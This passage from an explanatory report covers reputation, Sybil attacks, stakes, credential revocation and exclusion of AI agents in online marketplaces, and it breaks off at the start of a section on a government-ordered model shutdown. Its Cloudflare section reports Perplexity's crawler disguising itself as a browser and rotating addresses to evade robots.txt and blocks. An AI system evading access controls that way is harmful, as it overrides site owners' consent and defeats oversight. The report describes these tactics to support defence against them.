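The purpose of the accounts is less clear. Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as one would expect from bought praise. On BSC it lowered the score by about 9 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. Some of the feedback may come from automated programs designed to look active, regardless of which agent benefits, but that wouldn't make the scores any more useful to a customer.

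The ERC-8004 specification warns about Sybil attacks, and its designers never presented the raw average as trustworthy. The specification leaves it to others to build better scores from the public data. This is reasonable, and the open data allowed Xiong and colleagues to find the suspicious accounts. But they found no working system of reviewer reputation for customers to rely on.

### What the study recommends

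Xiong and colleagues would first have the identity registry use one standard test to distinguish working agents from reserved names, and hide inactive entries from searches. They would also give each tag a fixed unit and range, and use one standard tag for overall ratings. They want feedback to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify, or at least to be marked if it doesn't.

Xiong and colleagues also propose making influence over reputation scores more expensive. Reviewers might deposit money that they lose after a successful dispute, or their ratings might count in proportion to what they have paid. A default filter would group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, limit each group's influence and stop owners from rating their agents through accounts they funded. They didn't build or test any of these changes.

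To handle extreme ratings, they propose replacing the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, and limiting each reviewer's influence on the score. This would stop a single fake rating from ruining an honest agent's score, but it would also hide rare thefts. The median of the seller's 51 ratings is 100, and it would stay at 100 until about half the customers had lost their money. Distinguishing a malicious zero from a deserved one requires evidence of what happened, so for prepaid work, proof of payment and delivery matters more than the choice of average.

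### Separate records for different kinds of work

An agent may also be good at one job and bad at another. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Each entry would record the task, the outcome and the method used to check it, and would grade that check on how informative it was and how hard it would be to fool. An automated scan ranks lowest, a set of tests ranks higher, and a hostile expert review ranks highest.

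They illustrate this with a security audit for a financial program that handles 10 million dollars. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 percent success rate, but only 10 security jobs, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed only 50 debugging jobs but also 30 security audits, 85 percent of which expert reviewers judged successful. A single overall score would favour the first agent, the more experienced debugger. The cards favour the second, because debugging jobs don't count towards security work and expert reviews count for more than scans.

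A receipt for a returned file would be weak evidence that the seller did good work, since the file might still be full of duplicates. A program that counts the remaining duplicates would provide better evidence, and a person who compares a sample with the original would provide even better evidence.

Chishti and colleagues present a concept and report no experiment. The scores are supposed to weight entries by grade, but the grades only rank the checks, so a marketplace can't use them to determine how many automated tests are worth one expert review. Chishti and colleagues list measuring these grades as an open problem. They also acknowledge that agents may learn to pass familiar tests, and that agents and reviewers may collude.

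Separate cards for each kind of work make sense for skill but less so for honesty, because a theft should count against all of an agent's work. In the example, an agent that breaks the rules on a security job gets a mark on its security card. If the seller's theft appeared only on its data-cleaning card, it could take prepayments for translations the next day with a clean translation card.

### Limiting what fake identities can gain

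The protocol in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest customers can have at risk with a group of dishonest agents, however many identities the group creates. It doesn't try to detect fake reviewers. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 system for online marketplaces.

AgentValve records trust as amounts of money. Suppose a customer has extended 300 dollars of trust to a print shop's agent, and the print shop has extended 200 dollars of trust to a seller after a good job. The customer has never dealt with the seller and wants to pay it 200 dollars.

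1. Her software looks for a path from her to the seller with enough trust on every link. The path through the print shop will do.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the path, transfers the payment and reserves 200 dollars of trust on both links. No other payment can use that trust in the meantime.
3. If the file arrives and she gives positive feedback, the reserved trust becomes available again. She also gets a direct link to the seller worth 200 dollars.
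4. If she reports a theft, the reserved trust disappears. Her trust in the print shop falls to 100 dollars, and the print shop's trust in the seller falls to zero.
5. If she gives no feedback before a deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again, but she gets no new link.

Zhang, Luo and Kate prove that

F ≤ C,

where F is the most that honest agents could lose at a given moment, and C is the total trust that honest agents have extended to dishonest ones. Every payment from an honest customer to a dishonest seller has to cross a link from the honest group to the dishonest group, and no two payments can use the same trust at once. If the seller's company creates 10,000 agents that praise one another, F doesn't rise, because the links among those agents don't add any trust from honest customers.

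In a prototype test on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, the money at risk under AgentValve stayed the same as the number of fake identities rose from 1 to 10,000, while under two simple rules that added up all positive feedback it rose 10,000-fold. The comparison favours AgentValve because neither simple rule had any defence against fake identities. The proof already guarantees AgentValve's result, so the test mainly shows that the software behaves as designed.

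The main drawback is that honest sellers may find no path to new customers. In the Ethereum network, which had only 1,055 participants, 44 of 100 sample payments were impossible by any path because there wasn't enough trust between the two sides. The protocol allowed 50 of the 100 payments with the loosest limits on the length and number of paths, and only 13 with the tightest. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 participants, it allowed all of them under the loosest limits, but nobody knows whether a real market would become that dense. A typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to process on Ethereum, which is trivial for a 200-dollar order but a lot for an agent that earns 70 cents in total.

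The guarantee also depends on a set of initial participants who are the source of all trust in the network. Somebody has to choose them, and the proof assumes they are honest. Relying on chosen participants departs from ERC-8004's openness, but a scoring rule that treats all identities alike can't fully withstand Sybil attacks.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by falsely reporting thefts. They first have to earn trust by paying honest sellers, and they can destroy at most (H − 1) times what they have paid, where H is the greatest number of links in a path. If H is 10, a buyer who pays 100 dollars could destroy up to 900 dollars of other people's trust. The formula doesn't subtract refunds, so the attack may cost the buyer less than 100 dollars.

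AgentValve limits what the seller can gain from fake customers much more than what it can gain from real ones. If the seller did a good 200-dollar job for each of fifty honest customers, this would create 10,000 dollars of trust. The seller could then accept up to 10,000 dollars in prepayments at once and deliver nothing.

Zhang, Luo and Kate acknowledge that the limit also applies only to a single moment, so losses can add up over time. Suppose a customer has seven days to give feedback and the seller promises delivery within ten. The reserved trust becomes available again after seven days, before the customer knows that her file isn't coming, and the seller can use it to take another prepayment. The three researchers suggest different deadlines for different services, which would help if the seller couldn't choose its own deadline.

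## Cheap new identities and the use of stakes

A seller with a bad reputation can drop its identifier and return under a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. After a string of complaints, for example, the company behind "listclean-seller" can close that identity, register "tidylists" with a new key, and take its next prepayment with no complaints on its record. This breaks the reputation loop at the point where bad reports should start to reduce the seller's orders.

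eBay met the problem early. It let users change their names and carried their feedback over to the new name, but Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, noted that a user could register again with a new email address and leave no trace of the old comments. They worked out how much honest dealing can survive when a new name costs nothing.

### Why newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick model a large population of strangers who meet in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Some players leave and others arrive in each round.

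If names were permanent, the players could deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with whoever broke the rules in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, change names and be treated like any other newcomer. The remedy is to treat newcomers worse. Under what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record. A cheat who comes back under a new name has to go through this again.

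Mistreating newcomers seems unfair to people who really are new. Doing it only in rounds that follow some misconduct would rarely spare them, because people sometimes cheat by mistake, such as by pressing the wrong key, and in a large population somebody does so in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that under these conditions no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than always mistreating newcomers does. Established players have to do better than newcomers, or nobody would protect a good name, and the least wasteful way to ensure this is to let established players gain at newcomers' expense.

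The average loss is a fraction α/(2 − α) of the payoff from full cooperation, where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is 5 percent if a tenth of the players leave and 14 percent if a quarter do. A market of short-lived agents would therefore lose more than one in which sellers stay for years.

Dues for newcomers take different forms. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first. A new data-cleaning agent might have to deliver its first files before customers pay.

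### How large the dues must be

Suppose an honest seller earns 1 per period and values each period's income at 95 percent of the previous period's. Staying honest forever is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20. If the seller cheats, it collects a gain G in that period instead of its honest profit. It then restarts under a new name, earns nothing for k periods and goes back to earning 1 per period. Cheating does not pay if

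G ≤ (1 − 0.95^(k+1)) / 0.05.

| Periods without income (k) | Largest gain that does not tempt the seller | What the same wait costs an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 12.8 |

Without a wait, a seller gains from any theft worth more than one period's honest profit. The data-cleaning seller makes 50 dollars on an honest job and 200 on a dishonest one, so stealing a whole period's prepayments earns it 4 times its honest profit for that period. A wait of four periods deters that. But if the seller can take three times its usual number of orders before the complaints appear, it earns 12 times one period's honest profit, and the wait has to be 17 periods.

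Honest newcomers must wait just as long, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have started again under new identities. Ten periods of dues reduce the value of a new honest business from 20 to 12. If the software costs 15 to build, an honest developer would enter the market only if it had no dues.

The dues can benefit other participants. If a new seller works at cost for ten periods, its customers get cheap files, but nobody gains if customers avoid it instead. Friedman and Resnick accordingly find that dues paid to established players are more efficient than a slow start, in which newcomers deal in small amounts until they have built up a record.

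### Entry fees and one name per person

A marketplace could trust newcomers at once if it charged for each name, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheaters may be more than poorer participants can afford. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a fee of 100 hurts wealthy players only as much as a loss of 1. Cheating once gains a player 1, so the fee has to exceed about 100 to stop the wealthy from cheating and buying a new name. Poor players expect to earn at most 10 during their whole stay, so they would never pay it. For agents, such a fee would keep out hobbyists before it deterred a well-funded fraud operation. Identities anchored in hardware have the same weakness because the price of a chip acts as the fee.

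Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person one special name for a given area of activity, such as one auction site, and never a second. People may go on using ordinary names, but others will distrust them for it. The intermediary doesn't even have to know which name belongs to whom:

1. The applicant creates a new key pair, which will serve as the name, and seals the public key in a kind of digital envelope.
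2. She signs the outside with the key that proves her real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope. The signature passes through to the contents, as if there were carbon paper inside.
4. She opens the envelope and has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without dues and without excluding the poor. It depends entirely on the intermediary recognising repeat applicants in step 3. For AI agents, the applicant has to be a person or a company, because a company can produce as many agents as it likes. The supply of agent names is then limited only by the number of people and companies that can apply. Even this limit is weak for companies, because registering another company is much easier than becoming another person.

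### Many names at once

Whitewashing uses new names one after another, whereas a Sybil attack uses many at the same time. Agent identities are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve, count more than 550,000 of them in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why computers on an open network cannot stop this by themselves. A computer knows the others only through their messages. To find out whether two names belong to two machines, it can set both of them a task that one machine could not do alone in the time allowed. The task might use up the machine's bandwidth, its storage or its computing power. Douceur proves that such tests fail in several ways, which are easy to picture for a marketplace that makes new agents solve a puzzle:

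- If the puzzle takes an ordinary laptop one minute, a company with the power of a thousand laptops can get a thousand names accepted at once.
- If applicants may come one after another, a single laptop can register 1,440 names a day.
- If the marketplace also accepts anyone for whom ten accepted members vouch, an attacker who gets ten names through can vouch for any number of others.
- If 1,000 honest members each test applicants on their own schedule, and ten of them suffice as vouchers, one laptop can show a different name to each group of ten and end up with 100.

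The tests would work only if all machines were about equally powerful and everybody tested all applicants at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large network. A central authority that certifies identities avoids the problem, and it can be inconspicuous. Systems that identify computers by their internet addresses or by keys built into the hardware, for example, rely on whoever hands out the addresses or makes the chips.

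Douceur's result shows that only a central issuer can prevent Sybil attacks, not that having one is enough, though it is often read that way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for making sure that each applicant gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow. A central registry that issues a name to every agent with a valid email address would not stop anyone from getting many names.

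### Scores that treat everyone alike

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows a limit on how well a marketplace's scoring rule can deal with fake identities. As Hu and colleagues summarise the theorem, no reputation function is symmetric, Sybil-proof and nontrivial all at once. Symmetric means, as the computer scientist Traupman explains, that the scores stay the same if someone relabels the participants. Such a function uses only the pattern of ratings and gives nobody's opinion special weight in advance. A function is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by inventing identities, and trivial if it gives everyone the same score.

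To see why, suppose the seller's company builds a replica of the entire market out of identities it controls, with a fake counterpart for every customer and seller and the same ratings between them. The replica includes a double of the market's best seller. Because the pattern of ratings around the double matches the pattern around the original, a symmetric rule has to give both the same score, and the company now owns a top-rated seller. The argument assumes that names and ratings are free, which is nearly true on the ERC-8004 registries, where a fake rating costs a few cents or less.

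The theorem does not cover asymmetric rules. If the customer measures trust outwards from herself, or from a few participants she has chosen to believe, the replica gets no trust, because no rating leads into it from her side. EigenTrust does this with its starting participants, and AgentValve does it with its paths of trust.

This asymmetry puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because nobody has a link to them yet. AgentValve lets a new provider pay a trusted participant a fee for its first link. A seller that has destroyed its links and returns under a new name has to obtain a new one, but an honest newcomer pays the same fee. The fee is a monetary form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick found unavoidable.

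### Honest work or one theft

In Friedman and Resnick's game, the gain from cheating is the same for everybody. In a real market, a seller with a better reputation gets more orders and so holds more of other people's money. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this difference.

A seller's reputation has a level and a maturity, each between 0 and 1. Together they determine the volume v, the amount of money that customers entrust to the seller per period. In the numerical work, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity. A seller with a level of 0.98 handles about half the maximum volume if its maturity is 0.25 and almost all of it if its maturity is 1.

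In each period the seller chooses between honest work and one theft:

honest profit = f·v − a·s·v − cost of effort

profit from theft = (θ − s)·v − r

An honest seller keeps a share f of the volume as its fee, and a dishonest seller can steal a share θ. The stake s is a deposit, also a share of the volume, which the seller forfeits if it steals. The cost of locking up one unit of the deposit for one period is a, because the seller could have earned something with the money elsewhere. The restart cost r covers a new identity and the work of getting back into business.

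After honest work, the level moves towards the quality the seller delivered, and the maturity changes with the amount of new evidence. After a theft, the seller starts again near zero. The seller values the next period at a fraction β of the present one. Temptation is the total value of stealing now, including what the seller can earn afterwards, minus the total value of working honestly now.

### When a good name makes theft more attractive

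A seller with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating, which should make it less tempted, but it also has more to steal. It is easiest to see which effect is stronger if ratings change very slowly, so that an honest seller's volume stays practically constant.

Consider one extra dollar of volume and no stake. An honest seller earns f on it in every period, which is worth f/(1 − β) in total. A thief takes θ once. What happens after the restart doesn't depend on how good the old name was. Temptation therefore rises with reputation if θ exceeds f/(1 − β), or

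θ(1 − β) > f.

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 as their standard case. The condition then holds for every β below about 0.914. With a stake, the quantity whose sign matters becomes

(θ − s)(1 − β) − f + a·s.

At β = 0.9 it is 0.07 − 0.06 = +0.01 without a stake. With a stake of 0.3 that costs 0.02 to lock up, it is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.006 = −0.014. The stake has reversed the direction, and a better name now makes theft less attractive. The same comparison per dollar of volume looks like this:

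| Setting | Honest work forever | One theft | Effect of a better name |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.9, no stake | 0.60 | 0.70 | More temptation |
| β = 0.95, no stake | 1.20 | 0.70 | Less temptation |
| β = 0.9, stake of 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Less temptation |

The data-cleaning seller is in a better position than the standard case. It keeps 50 of every 200 dollars as honest profit and can steal all 200, so f is 0.25 and θ is 1. Its temptation to steal therefore rises with reputation only if β is below 0.75. The danger is greatest for agents that handle a lot of customers' money for a small fee, such as agents that book travel or make payments.

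How long a theft stays hidden also matters. Suppose a seller discounts the future by only 1 percent a week. If complaints reach the record within a week, the discount factor β is 0.99 and reputation deters the seller from stealing. If the seller can steal for ten weeks before customers notice, β falls to about 0.90. In the standard case, that drop makes stealing profitable for a seller with a good reputation. Faster reporting could therefore partly replace a stake.

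### The direction of temptation is not the decision

Temptation rises with reputation, but it may start so low that theft never becomes more profitable than honest work. In the standard case at β = 0.9 without a stake, with the restart cost of 0.05 that Gatta and colleagues use, honest work is worth 0.6v. Theft is worth 0.7v, minus the restart cost, plus about 0.005 for honest business under the new name. Theft is more profitable only if v is above roughly 0.45, so sellers with small or young reputations stay honest and those with the best ones steal. If the restart cost is 0.12, nobody steals, although temptation still rises with reputation.

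Temptation can also fall as reputation grows, as it does at β = 0.95 with free restarts and no stake. Theft still pays in this case for any seller whose volume is below about 0.27. Such a seller steals a little, restarts and steals again. The case somewhat exaggerates the appeal of petty theft, because ratings barely change and an honest newcomer therefore has no prospect of growing.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model, in which ratings move, by computer on a grid of 300 levels by 300 degrees of maturity. They measured the share of reputations at which theft is the better choice. A larger stake or a higher β generally reduced that share. When ratings moved only a thousandth of the way towards the new evidence each period, the results almost matched the simple formula, and raising the stake from 0 to 0.3 at β = 0.9 eliminated theft. The match became worse as the shift grew to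 a tenth or a fifth, and the temptation to steal rose with reputation in some places and fell in others.

Surprisingly, they also found that theft was generally less attractive when the thief had to restart under a new identity than when it carried on under the old one with a lower score. A single theft barely lowers a slow-moving rating, such as the plain average that stood at 98 after the seller's theft, so a thief who keeps the old name also keeps most of its business. But a seller with a choice will pick whichever option leaves it better off. Restarting therefore works as a punishment only if somebody forces it on the seller, either by closing the old account or by attaching the proven theft to it so prominently that customers leave.

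### How much to deposit

Reputation can reduce the stake needed to deter theft. With the standard figures and a locking cost of 0.02, a seller that cares nothing about the future needs a stake of about 60 percent of its volume to make theft unprofitable. For a seller with β = 0.9 and slow ratings, about 7 percent is enough. On a 200-dollar order, these stakes would be 120 dollars and 14 dollars. A marketplace doesn't know which kind of seller a newcomer is, so it would have to ask all newcomers for the larger stake or accept some thefts.

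The deposit has to grow with the money at risk, as it does in the model. A fixed deposit of 500 dollars would deter an agent from stealing two prepayments but not fifty.

Gatta and colleagues find that a higher stake never increases the effort that sellers who stay honest put into their work, and may reduce it. The cost of locking up the stake makes extra business less profitable, so good ratings are worth less. The customer might be certain to get her file but find more duplicates in it. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest stake that still prevents theft.

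If locking up money costs more per period than 1 − β, a larger stake can increase well-rated sellers' temptation to steal, because it reduces the income they protect by staying honest. Under the model's assumptions, this never leads an honest seller to steal. Those assumptions rule out stakes so expensive that honest work makes a loss, and Gatta and colleagues leave that case open. Marketplaces can lower the cost by paying interest on deposits or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

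### Whose money it is

A major advantage of a stake is that nobody has to find the culprit. Because the deposit is made in advance, the marketplace can take it even from an anonymous company or an agent that has no principal.

The risk of losing a stake may deter the company that deposited it without deterring the agent that decides whether to deliver. For example, an agent that maximises the balance of its trading account may ignore a deposit held elsewhere. The company then discovers the problem when it loses the deposit, and may fix the agent. If the stake comes out of the balance the agent is trying to increase, the loss at least counts in the agent's own objective.

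Honest sellers pay the cost of locking up the money and will presumably pass some of it on to customers. With a stake of 0.3 and a locking cost of 0.02, that cost is a tenth of the seller's fee. The deposit can be a bigger obstacle. A small developer with twenty 200-dollar orders open at once would need 1,200 dollars in cash before earning anything, so stakes exclude some of the same people as entry fees do.

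### Who decides that the seller cheated

Unlike an entry fee, which everyone pays, a bond requires someone to judge whether the player misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds only in a footnote, where they observe that a central authority has to make this judgment. They saw that as a drawback because many people on the internet distrusted such authorities.

Gatta and colleagues assume that every theft costs the thief its stake. If customers can prove only half of the thefts, then at β = 0.9 a stake of 0.3 costs a thief 0.15 on average. A theft is then worth 0.55 per dollar of volume, against 0.54 for honest work, and the temptation to steal rises with reputation again. False claims are also a problem. If the forfeited stake goes to the customer, she has a reason to claim that her file never arrived, and a seller that expects to lose stakes over false claims will charge more or leave.

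A program on a blockchain can verify that the customer paid, but not that the addresses are clean. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard from February 2026, deals with this by naming an evaluator for each job. The customer pays into escrow, the seller submits the work, and the evaluator decides whether the money goes to the seller or back to the customer. The seller can steal less because it never holds the prepayment. Escrow seems a better remedy than a stake for an agent that takes money and sends nothing, because a missing file is easy to establish and the seller doesn't have to raise extra money.

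Escrow has its own drawbacks. The seller works without knowing whether it will be paid, and the evaluator charges a fee and could side with one party. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick thought escrow was expensive to use. For a 2-dollar job, the evaluator may cost more than the job is worth, and accepting a small risk of theft is then probably cheaper.

### Buying a good name

A seller who wants to avoid the dues and the wait can buy somebody else's reputation. With ten periods of dues, an established name is worth 20 and a new one 12, so an honest newcomer or a cheat starting over would pay up to 8 for the established name. ERC-8004 makes the sale easy because each identity is a tradable token.

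The economist Steven Tadelis studied markets for names in 1999. Friedman and Resnick say that in his model, skilled sellers may sell their names to less skilled ones, so customers learn less from a good name than they otherwise would, but still learn something. They also describe a model he published in 2000, in which trade in names has a benefit. A seller about to retire normally has no reason to stay honest in its last weeks, but if it can sell its name privately when it leaves, it has a reason to protect its reputation until then.

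Whether that works for agents depends on who buys. For each dollar of volume that comes with the name, an honest buyer would pay up to f/(1 − β) and a thief up to θ. In the standard case at β = 0.9, the thief can offer 0.70 and outbid the honest buyer, who can offer 0.60. At β = 0.95, the honest buyer can offer 1.20 and wins. Thieves will pay the most for a good name under the same condition that tempts its owner to steal. A stake helps here as well, because the new owner has to deposit it too. With a stake of 0.3 at β = 0.9, the honest buyer can offer 0.54 and the thief only 0.40.

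A registry could show customers the date of every transfer and list the orders since then separately, as it might after a change of model. A public blockchain records the date when a token is sold. But the owner can also hand over the private key without transferring the token, or sell the whole company, and the registry entry would stay the same.

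## Withdrawing an agent's access

A stake deters theft only if somebody minds losing it. If complaints continue after a seller has lost its deposit, the marketplace can close the seller's account instead of trying to influence its behavior. Exclusion means refusing a party something it needs to act, such as a login, a payment channel or computing power. Exclusion is a form of incapacitation, so it doesn't depend on the agent or its company fearing the loss.

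### Four possible targets

A block can apply to one session, one credential, all of an operator's agents (its fleet) or a whole model.

| Target | What stops | Who can stop it | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One running job or conversation | Whoever runs the agent's software | The next order, in a new session |
| Credential | Everything that uses this key, at services that check it | The issuer, or any service for itself | The company's agents with other keys |
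| Operator's fleet | Every agent the company runs | A service that can recognise them all | Other companies' agents |
| Model | Every agent that runs on the model | The provider that hosts it | Agents on other models |

The right target depends on the cause. If hidden text in a customer's file hijacked one session, ending that session may be enough. If a thief has copied the seller's key, the issuer should revoke the credential and give the company a new one. But if the company planned the thefts, it can hand the orders to another of its agents, so the block must cover all of them. Blocking the model makes sense if the model itself is dangerous, but it also stops honest companies from using it.

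Ending a session requires control of the machine the agent runs on. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an NVIDIA platform, announced in September 2026, that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. A marketplace has no such control over the seller's computers and can only refuse to deal with the agent. Blocking a model also has a limit because, as Biometric Update points out, nobody can recall the weights once they have left the provider's control.

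### How revocation works

Revocation means declaring a credential invalid so that services refuse it. The declaration doesn't change anything inside the agent, which still has its private key and can still produce correct signatures. For the seller, the process could look like this:

1. The issuer gives the agent a credential that expires after an hour.
2. Shortly before it expires, the agent's software asks for a new one. The issuer checks whether the agent is still in good standing. If not, it refuses, and the old credential runs out.
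3. If an hour is too long to wait, the issuer adds the credential's serial number to a signed revocation list. Services download the list regularly or ask the issuer about a single credential.
4. When the agent presents its credential, the service checks the signature, the expiry time and the list. It turns the agent away if any check fails.

A marketplace can also refuse the agent under its own rules while the credential is still valid. That block applies only on that marketplace, whereas revocation by the issuer takes effect at every service that checks for it.

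The credential's lifetime matters most when services ignore the list. The seller takes 20 orders a week at 200 dollars each. If the issuer decides to exclude it just after a renewal, it can still take this much on average:

| Credential lifetime | Further orders | Further prepayments |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,040 | 208,000 dollars |
| One week | 20 | 4,000 dollars |
| One day | 3 | 570 dollars |
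| One hour | 0.1 | 24 dollars |

If services download the list of revoked credentials once a day, a revoked agent can keep operating for about as long as it could with a one-day credential. Checking with the issuer before every transaction removes this delay but reveals to the issuer where the agent does business. Services must also decide what to do when the issuer's server doesn't respond. Web browsers have traditionally accepted a certificate in that situation, so an attacker who could block the query could keep using a revoked one. Refusing every agent is safer but stops honest agents too. Short credential lifetimes have a similar problem, since a two-hour failure at the issuer would shut out every agent with a one-hour credential.

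Renewal works better than lists when nobody is paying attention, because an agent with an expiring credential loses access unless somebody acts to renew it. This could stop an agent that keeps trading after its owner dies. Software can request renewals automatically, though, so the issuer would have to require fresh confirmation from the registered principal every few months.

Companies may have a legal reason to build these controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to revoke its authority. Courts haven't yet settled how far that duty goes.

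### Sub-agents and unfinished orders

The seller has two sub-agents that remove duplicates, and one of them uses another firm's agent to look up postcodes. Revoking the seller's credential may not stop any of them, because each can hold its own token. The postal database will keep accepting the lookup agent's requests until that agent's token expires or the database checks the whole chain back to the seller. A simple precaution is to let no token outlast the one above it. If the seller's credential lasts an hour, every token that depends on it then expires within that hour.

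The other firm's agent should lose only the authority the seller gave it. It must keep its own credential, or one dishonest customer could put an innocent supplier out of business.

Suppose the seller has 12 paid orders open when the marketplace decides to block it, and 9 of the files are ready. Blocking it completely at once would leave all 12 customers with nothing. The marketplace could instead withdraw the agent's permission to accept orders or take out money, and give it three days to deliver files and issue refunds. The payment provider would hold the 2,400 dollars the customers paid. If the 9 files arrive, the provider would pay the seller 1,800 dollars and return 600 to the other three customers.

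Letting the agent finish its open orders isn't safe if an attacker controls it or it is breaking into other systems. The marketplace then has to cut it off at once, and a person at the company has to finish the orders by hand. A sudden cut may also fall between two steps, such as after the customer's card payment but before the marketplace has recorded the order. Somebody has to compare payments with orders afterwards to find customers who paid for an order that was never recorded.

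### Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, keeps a list of verified bots, automated visitors it accepts as well behaved. In August 2025 it removed the bots of Perplexity, whose AI answer engine gathers information from the web. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) explains why. Customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they blocked its two declared crawlers (programs that fetch pages).

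Cloudflare bought several new domain names that no search engine had indexed. It used a robots.txt file, which sets rules for automated visitors, to prohibit them from reading anything on each site. It also blocked the declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers still described their contents in detail.

According to Cloudflare, a second crawler had fetched the pages while posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac. It used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched addresses and networks when blocked. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, against 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT, by contrast, stopped when robots.txt forbade access, and stopped again when Cloudflare replaced that ban with a block page.

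When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list, traffic that carried Perplexity's name lost a privilege. To stop the disguised traffic, Cloudflare had to recognise it by its technical traits, which it added to a blocking rule that all its customers could use. When the block worked, Perplexity's answers drew on other sources and lacked details from the original pages. Exclusion therefore reduced what the system could do, although the information was sometimes available elsewhere.

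This is fairly good evidence that blocks can work on a visitor that tries to evade them, but it comes from a company that sells such blocks. Daring Fireball (2025) reported that Perplexity accused Cloudflare of incompetence and publicity-seeking and complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method. Cloudflare expected the disguised crawler to change as soon as the post appeared. Blocks that rely on technical traits therefore need constant maintenance, unlike blocks on crawlers that identify themselves truthfully.

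### Signed web requests

The label that Perplexity's declared crawler carried is a user-agent string, a line of text in which a program states what it is. Any program can write any string. Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for authenticating automated visitors, replaces this with a signature:

1. The operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, so a copy is useless on another site or the following week. The request also says where to find the key.
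3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the key and checks the signature.
4. The site applies its rule for that operator. It can admit the agent, refuse it, slow it down or restrict it to certain pages.

Cloudflare reported in 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests. A shop could admit that agent and refuse another without guessing which is which from network addresses. But if an operator uses one key for all its agents, a site that refuses the key excludes all of them. Cloudflare advises operators to use a separate bot for each activity, so that sites can accept some and refuse others.

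A site can infer much less from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. An operator that expects its agent to be unwelcome can leave the signature off and hope the agent passes for a person.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon tried to exclude an agent that didn't identify itself, an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the assistant looks like an ordinary customer to Amazon.

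Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon, but the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

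On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had therefore accessed Amazon, not the assistant. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime just to use an AI browser.

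MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter websites. It leaves other legal claims open, and Amazon can still set terms for its own customers. In practice, that may mean closing the account of a customer who shops with Comet, which penalizes the user and affects Perplexity only if users leave it.

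The seller agent is in a weaker legal position than Comet because it runs on its company's servers and contacts the marketplace directly. Ropes & Gray thinks a court might treat such a design differently. A marketplace that has closed the seller's account and told it to stay away would also have a clearer complaint than Amazon, whose customers were entitled to shop there.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

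The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with an order aimed only at foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government's letter arrived on 12 June and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order applied immediately and Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it had to either violate the order or cut off people the order didn't cover.

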